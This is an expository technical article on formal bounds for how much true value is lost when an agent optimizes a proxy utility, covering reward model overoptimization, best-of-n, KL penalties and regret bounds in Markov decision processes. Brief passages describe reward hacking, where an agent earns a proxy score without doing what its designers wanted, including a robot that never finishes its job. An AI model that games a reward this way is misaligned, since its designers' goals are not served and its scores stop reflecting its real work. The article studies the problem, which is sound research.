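# How much true value is lost when an approximate utility function is optimized: formal bounds

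## What is measured: true utility, proxy, error and value lost

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is, and an agent that uses one acts to make the expected number high. Designers of AI systems, like managers and regulators, seldom have the function they really want, so they use an approximation, such as a score fitted to human ratings or an exam result. When the agent optimizes the approximation, some true value is lost. The loss depends on the size of the mismatch, which outcomes it affects, and how hard the agent searches for high scores. Researchers in reinforcement learning and AI alignment have proved bounds on the loss under various assumptions. These bounds are relevant to the fragility of value, the claim that optimizing for slightly wrong values yields a future worth almost nothing.

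A good approximation can still lead to a worse choice. For example, a doctor has four treatments to choose from. Each treatment's value is the number of healthy years it would add to the patient's life, but the doctor has only a computer forecast of that number.

| Treatment | True years V | Forecast U | Error X = U − V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 7.7 | −0.3 |
| B | 7.5 | 7.9 | +0.4 |
| C | 6.0 | 6.2 | +0.2 |
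| D | 2.0 | 1.9 | −0.1 |

The forecasts are good. The largest error is under five months, the average size is three months, and the one bad treatment is clearly ranked last. But a doctor who follows the forecasts prescribes B, and the patient gets 7.5 years instead of the 8 that A would give. This half-year loss is larger than any single error in the table because the errors on A and B both favor B. The forecast is 0.3 years too low for A and 0.4 too high for B, which together outweigh the real gap of 0.5. The errors on C and D cause no loss.

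True utility, V, is how good an outcome really is. The proxy, U, is the function the agent optimizes. The error, X, is the proxy minus the true utility at a given outcome, so U = V + X. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the same notation. The uniform error is the largest absolute error over all outcomes, here 0.4. Regret is the best achievable true utility minus the true utility obtained, here 0.5.

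Proxies are needed because nobody can observe V in practice. To measure a proxy's error, experimenters use a stand-in for V. For a language model, the proxy is usually a reward model, a network trained on human or AI judgements to score outputs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with one large reward model and trained smaller ones on its judgements. The large model's score, called the gold reward, stands in for V, so the smaller models' error can be calculated for every output.

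### Policies, and choices that follow one another

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The base policy is the starting point for optimization. For a language model, it is the model before training against the reward. If the doctor's base policy is to pick a treatment at random, patients gain 5.875 years on average. Following the forecast adds about 1.6 years to that average, out of a possible 2.1. The same result can be described less favorably as a loss of half a year compared with the best possible choice.

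*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is one of several works that measure the gain over the base policy instead of regret. When true utility has no upper limit, there is no best achievable value to subtract from, so only the gain can be stated. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where the proxy score rises without limit but the gain in true utility is zero.

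For choices made in sequence the standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. As Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define it, an MDP has states, actions, a distribution over starting states, probabilities for where each action leads, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times its face value. The value of a policy π is the expected discounted sum,

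J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ].

True utility given step by step in this way is called true reward, and the uniform error here is the largest absolute error over all state-action pairs. Text generation fits this model. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward comes when the text is complete.

The discount factor γ determines how much errors in each step's reward add up. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. A proxy that overstates each step's reward by 0.01 therefore overstates the total by 0.1 when γ = 0.9 and by 1 when γ = 0.99.

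J(π) can also be written as a sum of the rewards for all state-action pairs, each weighted by the discounted number of times the policy visits that pair, a quantity called the occupancy measure. The error in a policy's value is the sum of the reward errors with the same weights. Because the weights change with the policy, an error in pairs that the base policy almost never visits has almost no weight at the start and may have most of the weight after optimization.

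### Setting a scale

Preferences fix a utility function only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. Multiplying every V by 12, or adding 100 to each, doesn't change the choices of an agent that maximizes expected V. In months rather than years, the uniform error in the treatment table is 4.8 and the regret is 6. The size of an error is therefore meaningful only relative to a scale, and conventions differ. Karwowski and colleagues rescale each reward function so that the worst policy has value 0 and the best has value 1, which makes the doctor's half-year regret 0.083. Gao and colleagues shift scores so that the base policy averages 0 and give the gold reward a variance of 1, which makes the same regret about 0.21.

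When regret is measured as a fraction of the range from worst to best, a large loss can look small if the range includes a disastrous option. Adding a fifth treatment that would cost the patient 40 years of life lowers the regret of choosing B from 0.083 to 0.01, though the patient loses the same half-year as before.

The proxy's scale is arbitrary. A forecast that is exactly 100 too high for every treatment has a uniform error of 100 but a regret of zero. The difference between U and V is meaningful only once U is on the same scale as V.

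### Four models of optimization

"Optimizing the proxy" can refer to several procedures, and a theorem about one need not hold for another. The procedures differ in what stays fixed during the search and in how much optimization pressure they apply, meaning how far selection for the proxy moves outcomes away from the base policy.

Exact maximization fixes only the set of available policies. The agent knows what each policy would cause and chooses the one with the highest expected U. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this model for a very capable agent, with true utility between −1 and 1.

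The agent can instead keep only the outcomes whose proxy score clears a fixed threshold, with the same relative odds as under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this could describe a satisficing agent, which chooses at random among acceptable actions. With a threshold of 6, the doctor prescribes A, B or C with probability one third each.

Best-of-n draws n samples from the base policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats it as perhaps the simplest way to optimize a proxy. It is easy to analyse because only the ranking of the scores matters, so any transformation of U that preserves the order leaves the result unchanged.

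The remaining model is maximization with a KL penalty, and it needs a measure of distance from the base policy. KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For an optimized policy π and a base policy π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(o) · log( π(o) / π₀(o) ),

summed over outcomes o, with natural logarithms. The ratio inside the logarithm is the coverage of an outcome: how much more often the optimized policy reaches it than the base policy did.

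Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, work through a case with two outcomes, one good and one bad, which the base policy produces equally often. Best-of-2 with an accurate proxy raises the probability of the good outcome to 3/4. The divergence is 0.75 · log 1.5 + 0.25 · log 0.5, or about 0.13 nats. As n grows, the good outcome approaches certainty and the divergence approaches its upper limit of log 2, about 0.69 nats. If the good outcome had started with a probability of one in a thousand, making it certain would have required a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. In general, restricting the base policy to a subset of outcomes produces a divergence equal to minus the logarithm of that subset's probability under the base policy.

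Beirami and colleagues chose the two-outcome case to correct a common formula. The formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-n, but many papers had treated it as the exact value. The bound is close only when each outcome is so improbable that n draws seldom repeat, as with long texts. The formula grows without limit as n increases and reaches 10 nats at about 60,000 samples.

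The penalized objective is E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where β is fixed and sets how much proxy score is subtracted for each nat of divergence. The best policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to π₀(o) · exp(U(o)/β). A large β keeps this policy almost the same as the base policy π₀, and a β near zero approaches exact maximization of U over the outcomes π₀ can produce. Developers commonly train language models on this objective with a reward model as U, and they often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. Aouad and colleagues instead fix a limit on the divergence itself. Unlike best-of-n, the penalized objective is sensitive to the proxy's scale, since multiplying U by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by ten.

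Applied to the doctor's four treatments, with a random pick as base policy, the models give these results:

| Model | What stays fixed | Average V | Regret | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | – | 5.88 | 2.12 | 0 |
| Exact maximization | the menu | 7.50 | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| Threshold at U = 6 | the bar | 7.17 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Best-of-2 | the number of draws | 7.03 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
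| KL penalty, β = 1 | the price of a nat | 7.56 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The penalized policy does better than exact maximization because it still prescribes A about four times in ten. Four treatments are far too few to rank the methods, and KL is a poor measure for comparing them anyway. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-n, both in reaching the highest gold reward and in going past it. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, and a well-aimed change that adds very little KL can alter behaviour a great deal.

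### Tails

An agent that selects for high U also selects for high X, so the errors that matter most are the large positive ones, even if they are rare under the base policy. The tail of the error distribution describes how rare they are. An error is light-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, X is heavy-tailed when eᵗˣ · Pr(X > x) goes to infinity with x for every t > 0.

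A normally distributed error with standard deviation 1 is light-tailed. It exceeds 5 about three times in ten million draws and exceeds 10 about eight times in 10²⁴. An error that follows the power law Pr(X > x) = 1/x³, for x of at least 1, exceeds 5 in eight draws per thousand and 10 in one per thousand, and each doubling of the threshold divides the probability by eight. An error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion, so a search through a few billion candidates would likely include one. The standard deviation of this power law is about 0.87, slightly less than that of the normal error, so checking the typical error size on ordinary outcomes would do little to reveal the risk of extreme errors.

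A finite set of outcomes has a largest error, so the error cannot strictly have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution models it well over its range. The tail depends on the base policy as well as the error, because a base policy that produces different outcomes leads to different errors.

### What one may know about an error

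Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the saying that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For reinforcement learning, Karwowski and colleagues interpret it as predicting that true reward first rises with optimization pressure and then, past some point, falls. Overoptimization is the falling stage, where the proxy score rises while true utility declines.

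Goodhart's law does not quantify the loss, and it does not hold for every error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the error distribution determines whether optimizing the proxy too far is useless for the true goal or harmful to it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) addresses the case where the error depends on the true utility. The form of that dependence then affects the result along with the tail.

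The loss also depends on which outcomes the error affects. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a high proxy score for a bad output can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent earns the score without doing what its designers wanted. If the bad output gets only a middling score, the best output still scores highest, so an exact maximizer would lose nothing. But a policy that learns in small steps can stall near the bad output if it starts out more likely to produce that output than the best one.

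| What one knows about the error X | The question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Its maximum over all outcomes | What is the most that an exact maximizer of U could lose? |
| Its average under the base policy | How much could a policy lose if it stays close to the base policy? |
| Its tail under the base policy | Does harder selection keep adding true utility, or only larger errors? |
| Its dependence on V | Are the outcomes with the highest proxy scores worse than ordinary ones? |
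| Its structure: the outcomes, states or attributes it affects | Which options does the error promote, and can the agent reach them? |

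## A bound when the error is small everywhere

Suppose the proxy U is within ε of the true utility V for every outcome. An agent that picks the outcome with the highest U then loses at most 2ε of true utility. The largest error in the doctor's forecasts was 0.4 years, so the loss could be at most 0.8 years. The actual loss was 0.5 years.

The proof compares the truly best option with the option the agent chooses, and splits the regret into three differences:

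V(best) − V(chosen) = [V(best) − U(best)] + [U(best) − U(chosen)] + [U(chosen) − V(chosen)].

The equation always holds, because the terms in U cancel. The middle difference is zero or negative, since no option has a higher proxy score than the chosen one. The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the proxy underestimates the best option, plus the amount by which it overestimates the chosen option. Neither amount can exceed ε, so the regret can't exceed 2ε. For the doctor, the three differences are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 0.5.

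Errors on all other options do not affect the bound. A forecast of −50 years for treatment D would not change the doctor's choice or the loss. Overestimates are more dangerous, because a large enough one can make any bad option the chosen one. The 2ε guarantee therefore holds whenever the proxy overestimates no option by more than ε and underestimates the best option by no more than ε, which is a slightly weaker condition than a small error everywhere. A designer who is unsure about an option can deliberately give it a low score, and the guarantee still holds unless that option was the best one.

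The proof doesn't depend on the number of options or the optimization pressure, so the loss is at most 2ε whether an agent searches four candidates or a billion.

Real agents rarely find the exact maximum of U. If the agent's choice scores η below the highest proxy score, the middle difference can be as large as η, and the regret is at most 2ε + η. The same bound holds for policies that choose at random, because the average of errors no larger than ε is also no larger than ε. For example, the doctor's KL-penalized policy has an average forecast of 7.66 years against a maximum of 7.9, so η is 0.24 and the bound on regret rises from 0.8 to 1.04. The policy's actual regret was 0.44, less than the exact maximizer's 0.5, so weaker optimization can reduce the loss even though it loosens the guarantee.

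### Constant errors and the spread

The errors enter as the difference X(chosen) − X(best), so any part of the error that is the same for every option cancels. The forecast that is 100 years too high for every treatment causes zero regret, but the 2ε bound allows a loss of 200 years.

A better bound is the spread of the error, its largest value minus its smallest, which never exceeds 2ε. For the doctor, the spread is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7 years, while 2ε is 0.8. The spread also equals twice the smallest uniform error achievable by adding a constant to the proxy. For example, subtracting 0.05 from each of the doctor's forecasts leaves errors between −0.35 and 0.35.

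An exact maximizer's choice doesn't depend on the proxy's scale either, so anyone checking a proxy for such an agent may use the shift and multiplier that make the spread smallest.

### Choices that follow one another

The same proof works for Markov decision processes if each policy counts as one option. A policy's occupancy measure counts its visits to each state-action pair. If the reward error is at most ε for every pair, the error in the policy's value is at most ε times the sum of these counts, and the loss is at most twice that.

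| How rewards add up | Total weight | Loss at most |
|---|---|---|
| Average per step | 1 | 2ε |
| Sum over H steps | H | 2εH |
| Discounted sum | 1/(1 − γ) | 2ε/(1 − γ) |

The per-step form, which the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner applies to the fragility of value, also follows from a more general result. In *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019) studied environments where rewards and transition probabilities change over time and an agent can reach any state from any other. They proved that a policy that is optimal in one such environment earns nearly as much per step in a similar one. If only the rewards differ, by at most ε, the shortfall is at most ε. Applying the result in both directions between the proxy and the true reward gives the per-step bound of 2ε.

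Researchers also use these bounds when they alter rewards on purpose. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) adds random noise to reward data to protect privacy. If the noise never exceeds ζ, it contributes 2KHζ to the regret over K episodes of H steps. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) uses a similar lemma to show that an optimal policy for slightly perturbed rewards is near-optimal for the original ones.

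Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy is off by at most ε = 0.01 at every step. The largest possible discounted total is 100, and the loss is at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 2. The bound is 2ε, or 2%, of the largest possible total for any discount factor, because both are proportional to 1/(1 − γ).

No smaller multiple of ε would be correct in general. Suppose the agent faces the same two options at every step:

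| Option | True reward | Proxy reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5100 | 0.5000 | −0.0100 |
| B | 0.4901 | 0.5001 | +0.0100 |

The agent takes B every time and loses 0.0199 per step, or 1.99 in discounted total. Adjusting both of B's rewards so that the proxy scores come closer to a tie brings the loss arbitrarily close to 2. The loss gets this large only when the proxy underestimates the best option by the full ε, overestimates its rival by the full ε, and scores the two almost equally. The loss is often far smaller in problems where the agent can adjust its choice smoothly.

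A constant error in each step's reward causes no loss of true value if every policy runs for the same number of steps, and the spread can then replace 2ε in all three formulas. If the agent can end the task, a constant error may cause a large loss. For example, a robot might have a true reward of −0.05 per step until it finishes a job and 0 afterwards. A proxy that is 0.1 too high during the job gives +0.05 per step, so the robot maximizes the proxy by never finishing. The error is 0.1 during the job and 0 after it, so it isn't constant over all states.

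### Error in an estimate of long-run value

So far the agent has known exactly how much proxy reward each policy would collect. Many reinforcement learning systems instead learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward the agent can still collect from each state, and choose the action that looks best one step ahead. The estimate can be wrong even if the reward is correct.

Let J\*(s) be the largest expected discounted reward obtainable from state s, and Ĵ(s) the agent's estimate of it. The greedy policy picks, in each state, the action with the highest immediate reward plus γ times the expected Ĵ of the next state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that if Ĵ is within ε of J\* in every state, the greedy policy loses at most

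2γε/(1 − γ)

from any starting state. This tightened an earlier bound by Dimitri Bertsekas by a factor of γ.

Their proof starts from the state where the greedy policy loses the most value, L. The agent prefers its own action there to the optimal one, and its estimate of what follows each action is off by at most γε. By the argument with three differences, its action would be at most 2γε worse than the optimal one if the agent then acted optimally. But it continues with the greedy policy, which loses at most L from the next state on, or γL after discounting. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

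Singh and Yee extended the bound to two other cases. If the agent also misjudges each immediate reward by up to α, the bound becomes (2γε + 2α)/(1 − γ). If the agent estimates the long-run value of each action directly, as in Q-learning, and each estimate is within ε of the true value, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ).

These formulas resemble the one for reward error, but ε is now on a different scale. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, J\* can be anywhere between 0 and 100. An estimate of J\* with an error of up to 1% of that range has ε = 1, and the bound on the loss is 198. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same figure, a loss of up to 198% from an error of 1%, and describes the bound as "pessimistic but finite". But with nonnegative rewards the loss cannot exceed 100% anyway, so the bound adds no information.

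The bound for a proxy reward also depends on which formula is used. An agent that plans perfectly for a reward with error α has a value function off by up to α/(1 − γ). Substituting this into the combined formula of Singh and Yee gives a bound of 2α/(1 − γ)², which is 200 for α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The direct argument gives 2. Both bounds are valid, but the larger one allows the errors in Ĵ to vary freely from state to state, which they can't do when they all come from one proxy reward that the agent optimizes perfectly.

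As Singh and Yee point out, nobody can compute ε in practice because that requires J\*. The Bellman error can be used instead and doesn't require J\*. It is the largest gap, over all states, between Ĵ(s) and the value found by looking one step ahead from s and using Ĵ for the next state. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) uses a bound that Ronald Williams and Leemon Baird proved in 1993. Under this bound, the greedy policy loses at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the Bellman error. First bounding ε by the Bellman error divided by 1 − γ gives a looser bound, 100 times as large when γ = 0.99.

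The Bellman error is defined relative to a given reward function. If that function is a proxy, a Bellman error of zero means only that the agent optimizes U perfectly. The loss of true utility still depends on X.

### Error in the model of the environment

An agent can have the right reward and still plan badly because it is wrong about what its actions lead to. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the standard result on this, the simulation lemma. It compares an environment with a model whose rewards and transition probabilities are each within α of the true ones. Every policy's discounted return in the model is within ε of its real return if α is at most of the order of

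(ε/(N·T·G))²,

where N is the number of states, T is the number of steps after which discounting makes the remaining reward negligible, and G is the largest return possible in T steps. There is a version for undiscounted rewards too, which covers policies whose average return settles within about T steps. In both cases, the three differences show that an agent which plans perfectly in the model loses at most 2ε in reality.

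The square comes from how Kearns and Singh treat rare transitions. A small absolute error in a rare transition's probability can be a large relative error, so they set aside all paths that include a transition with probability below a cutoff β. Such paths are unlikely, and together they change the return by at most about (α + 2β)·N·T·G. On the remaining paths, each transition probability has a relative error of at most α/β, which compounds over T steps. Raising β reduces this relative error but sets aside more paths. Choosing β = √α keeps both effects small, but it requires α to shrink with the square of ε.

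This requirement is extremely strict. With 1,000 states, γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of 1 out of a maximum value of 100, α would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵. Kearns and Singh's requirement grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and later versions are much sharper. Jamieson, in lecture slides for a University of Washington course, states the lemma as an exact equation when the rewards are correct. In this equation, the difference between a policy's real value and its value in the model is a discounted sum of one-step errors, each of which is the error in the transition probabilities multiplied by the policy's real value from the possible next states. In the 1,000-state example, this version requires each probability to be accurate only to within about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

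Even in the sharper version, an error in transition probabilities can cost far more than an equal error in reward. A wrong reward miscounts one step, but a wrong transition changes everything that comes after it. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) puts all three kinds of error into one bound for an agent that looks one step ahead:

2 · [γε + α + γα · (range of J)/2] / (1 − γ).

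Here ε is the error in the value function, and α bounds both the error in each step's reward and the sum of the errors in the transition probabilities over all possible next states. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the reward term adds 2 to the bound, and the transition term adds 99 if state values can range from 0 to 100.

An unforeseen breakdown can cause such a loss. Suppose one machine earns 1 per step but has a 0.5% chance at each step of breaking down for good, while another earns 0.99 per step and never breaks. A model that leaves out the breakdowns has a total transition error of only 0.01, because its probability that the first machine keeps working is 0.005 too high and its probability that the machine breaks is 0.005 too low. In the model the first machine is worth 100 and the second 99, so the agent chooses the first. In reality the first machine is worth about 67, so the agent loses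 about 32 compared with choosing the second.

The same pattern holds without discounting. Over H steps, optimizing a reward with error ε loses at most 2εH, whereas *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a transition error of ε can shift the optimal value by up to H²ε. For average reward per step, Ortner and colleagues bound the shift in the best average by the transition error times a number that measures how much better it is to start in one state than in another. With rewards between 0 and 1, this number is at most the environment's diameter, the expected time to get between the two states that are hardest to travel between. If the agent can get from any state to any other within ten steps on average, a transition error of 0.01 shifts the best average reward by at most 0.1. The bound is therefore small when the agent can recover quickly from a wrong turn, but this form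 of it doesn't apply when the agent can break down permanently.

The bounds compare as follows for γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, when at most 100 is at stake:

| What is wrong | Size of the error | Loss at most |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at each step | 0.01 | 2 |
| Estimated long-run value of each state | 1 (1% of its range) | 198 |
| Estimated long-run value of each action | 1 (1% of its range) | 200 |
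| Transition probabilities, summed over next states | 0.01 | 99 |

### When the guarantee is empty

A limit on the loss is useful only if it is smaller than what the agent could gain by optimizing. In the reward example with a bound of 2, suppose the base policy earns 99 out of 100. Optimization can add at most 1, but the bound guarantees only that the optimized policy earns at least 98, so the agent might do better by keeping the base policy.

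Rearranging the three differences shows that the true gain over the base policy is at least the gain in proxy score minus 2ε. The doctor forecasts that treatment B will give about 2.0 more years than a random pick. Subtracting 2ε, or 0.8 years, leaves a guaranteed gain of about 1.2 years, and the actual gain was 1.6. If the forecast gain were less than 0.8 years, the forecasts alone would not show that following them was better than choosing at random.

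Singh and Yee also warn that an agent can fail its task even when the loss is small. Suppose an agent's only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 20 steps away, and γ is 0.5. Reaching the goal is then worth about a millionth at the start, so a policy that never reaches it has a regret of only that amount.

The harder problem is establishing ε. A uniform bound must hold for every outcome the agent could bring about, including those nobody has examined. If testers draw 10,000 outputs from the base policy and find no error above ε, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of its outputs have a larger error. Some outputs may still have a larger error, and an exact maximizer may pick one of them. Similarly, suppose the doctor's clinic adds the treatment that shortens the patient's life by 40 years, and the untested forecast for it is +8. The doctor now prescribes it,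 and the patient loses 48 years compared with treatment A, although the forecasts for the other four treatments are as accurate as before.

The maximum error can sometimes be bounded. Researchers who add noise to rewards for privacy know the noise distribution because they choose it. With finitely many state-action pairs, they can add up the small probabilities that the noise is too large at each pair, which bounds the probability that it is too large at any of them. For infinitely many pairs, *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* uses a reward that is a weighted sum of bounded features, so a bound on the noise in the weights also bounds the reward error everywhere.

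Structure can also make it practical to find the largest error. A network of 30 machines, each working or broken, has about a billion states, and the number doubles with each added machine. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* finds the maximum Bellman error in such networks without listing the states, using the fact that each machine directly affects only a few others. But this works because a computer can evaluate both sides of the comparison in any state. When V is what people really want, it has no formula, and someone must judge an actual outcome for each check.

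Kearns and Singh dealt with unseen states by assuming the worst about them. Their algorithm treats a state as known only after trying every action there often enough for its estimates to be accurate with high probability. Its model merges all other states into a single one that the agent can never leave and that gives zero reward, the lowest possible. A policy that does well in this pessimistic model does at least about as well in reality, because the model never overestimates a policy's value by much. However, the best policy may pass through states that were merged into the zero-reward state. Kearns and Singh proved that in this case some policy has a substantial chance of reaching an unknown state within T steps, so the agent can go there and learn its reward. This relies on the agent observing the true reward when it arrives. A language model that produces an unfamiliar text receives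 only the reward model's score, so the text's true reward stays unknown until a person judges it.

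## When the loss is far smaller than that bound

The loss comes close to the 2ε bound only when two options nearly tie on proxy score. If the best option is far enough ahead of the rest, a small error can't change the choice and the loss is zero. If value varies smoothly around a peak, a small error moves the choice only slightly, and the loss shrinks with the square of the error.

### A clear winner

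Suppose the best option's true utility exceeds every other option's by more than 2ε. Errors of at most ε on each option can't close that gap, so the best option still scores highest and the agent picks it.

If some rivals are less than 2ε worse than the best option, only those rivals can cause a loss. For the doctor, 2ε is 0.8 years. Treatments C and D are 2 and 6 years worse than A, so forecasts within 0.4 years of the truth could not lead the doctor to prescribe them. The doctor could only mistakenly prescribe B, which is 0.5 years worse than A, so the loss is at most 0.5 years rather than 0.8.

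The doctor doesn't know the true values but can do a similar check on the forecasts. If one option's proxy score is more than 2ε (here 0.8 years) above another's, its true value is also higher. B's forecast is 1.7 years above C's and 6 years above D's, so B is certainly better than both. B's forecast is only 0.2 years above A's, so A may be better than B, but by no more than 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 years.

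### Many decisions, few of them close

A reinforcement learning agent makes a choice in every state it visits, and some of those choices will be near-ties. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, asked how common they are. The action gap in a state with two actions is the difference between their long-run values, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards. Farahmand's condition is that, among the states an optimal policy visits, the share with a gap above 0 but no larger than t is at most

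c · t^ζ

for some constants c and ζ. With c = 1 and ζ = 0 this assumes nothing. With ζ = 1, halving t halves the limit on the share of near-ties.

Suppose the agent's estimate of each action's long-run value is off by at most ε. It picks the wrong action only in states where the gap between the best and second-best actions is 2ε or less, and each such mistake loses at most 2ε. These states make up at most c · (2ε)^ζ of the total, so the loss is at most c · (2ε)^(1+ζ). When ζ = 1, this bound is proportional to the square of the error.

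To bound the total loss, Farahmand multiplies this by a concentrability coefficient, a discounted sum of how many times more often any policy could reach a state than an optimal policy does. If some policy can reach states that the optimal policy never visits, the coefficient is infinite, so the theorem gives no finite bound.

Farahmand illustrated the effect on a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95, using value iteration, which improves its estimates step by step. After k steps, the largest error was roughly proportional to γᵏ and the loss was roughly proportional to γ^(1.85k), so the loss fell about seventyfold each time the error fell tenfold.

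*Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Kallus and Uehara, 2021) extended the argument to any finite number of actions. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from records of another policy's decisions, such as hospital records. The paper's margin condition has the same form as Farahmand's, but the gap is between the best action and the best of the inferior ones. The condition must hold for the states visited by each policy the agent might learn.

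Earlier analyses bounded the regret by a multiple of 1/√n for n recorded transitions. Hu and colleagues proved that if the estimates have a typical error of aₙ, and much larger errors are exponentially unlikely, the regret shrinks like aₙ^(1+ζ). For the linear methods they studied, aₙ is of order 1/√n, so ζ = 1 gives a regret of order 1/n. Quadrupling the data then divides the bound by four instead of two. They simulated a problem with two actions and a continuous range of states, using 64 to 512 transitions and 70 runs at each sample size. The regret shrank roughly as n^(−0.96), close to the predicted 1/n.

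The value ζ = 1 is typical when states vary continuously. For example, states may lie along a line, with one action better on the left and the other on the right. The gap is then zero where the actions are equally good and grows steadily on both sides, so the share of states with a gap below t is proportional to t. Hu and colleagues proved this for linear value functions, provided that the visited states aren't concentrated at any one point. With finitely many states there is a smallest gap, and the regret falls exponentially once the typical error is below half of it. This gap may be tiny, so the fast decline may start only with a great deal of data. Statisticians also use margin conditions this way outside reinforcement learning. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025), for instance, uses one to tighten a regret bound.

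These theorems are about errors in long-run values, and a proxy reward with an error of r at each step can shift long-run values by r/(1 − γ). Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and under any policy at most a fraction t/20 of visits are to states with a gap of t or less. The two arguments then give these bounds:

| Reward error per step | Error in long-run values | Loss at most, direct 2ε argument | Loss at most, gap argument |
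|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

In this example, the gap argument helps only if the proxy's error is already below a thousandth per step. The rates in n also describe an error that shrinks with more data, and a proxy's error may not shrink. If raters prefer flattering answers, collecting more of their ratings gives a more precise estimate of the wrong reward.

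### A smooth peak

For a continuous choice, such as a dose or a budget, there is no gap in value between the best option and the rest, because its neighbours are almost as good. But a small error usually leads the agent to one of those neighbours, so the loss is still small.

Let V have its maximum at x\*, away from the edges of the feasible set, and write the error as X = εh, where h lies between −1 and 1. For a small step d away from x\*,

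V(x\* + d) ≈ V(x\*) − ½ dᵀHd

X(x\* + d) ≈ X(x\*) + ε gᵀd.

Here H is the curvature of true utility, the matrix of its second derivatives with the sign reversed, and g is the gradient of h at x\*. V has no first-order term because its slope is zero at the peak. The proxy is highest where the two slopes cancel, at Hd = εg, so the agent moves by d = εH⁻¹g. Substituting this into the first line gives the loss:

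½ ε² gᵀH⁻¹g.

For example, suppose the true utility on the interval from −1 to 1 is V = −x² and the proxy is −x² + 0.1x. The true optimum is x = 0, where V = 0, but the proxy peaks at x = 0.05, where V = −0.0025. The largest error is 0.1, so the general bound is 0.2, which is 80 times the actual loss of 0.0025. Halving the error halves the bound but divides the loss by four.

The formula depends on the slope of the error, which can be large even when the error is small. A bound on the loss can be derived without approximations if the curvature of V is at least m in every direction throughout a convex feasible set, the slope of the error never exceeds L, and the proxy's maximum isn't at an edge. At that maximum the slopes of V and X cancel, so the slope of V is at most L. Since V has curvature of at least m, it can rise by at most L²/(2m) from there, which is therefore the largest possible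 loss. In the example, L = 0.1 and m = 2, which gives exactly 0.0025.

### Flat maxima

Decision analysts call this effect the flat maximum. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) remark in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* that researchers had rediscovered it, "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". Psychologists were dismayed because they had paid people for accurate answers and found that the payments gave little incentive to answer optimally.

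In one of their examples, a person says which of two objects is brighter and earns one cent if right and nothing if wrong. The person answers "the first" whenever they judge the probability that the first is brighter to be above some cutoff. The best cutoff is 1/2. If all probabilities are equally common, the expected payment is a quadratic function of the cutoff, with a maximum of 0.75 cents. Any cutoff between 1/4 and 3/4 loses at most about 8% of that maximum. Even picking a new cutoff at random on every trial loses no more than 12%.

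The action-gap argument explains why. A cutoff of 0.6 changes the answer only when the probability is between 0.5 and 0.6, which is one trial in ten. In those trials the two answers are nearly equally good, so the change costs only 0.1 cents on average. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 cents per trial.

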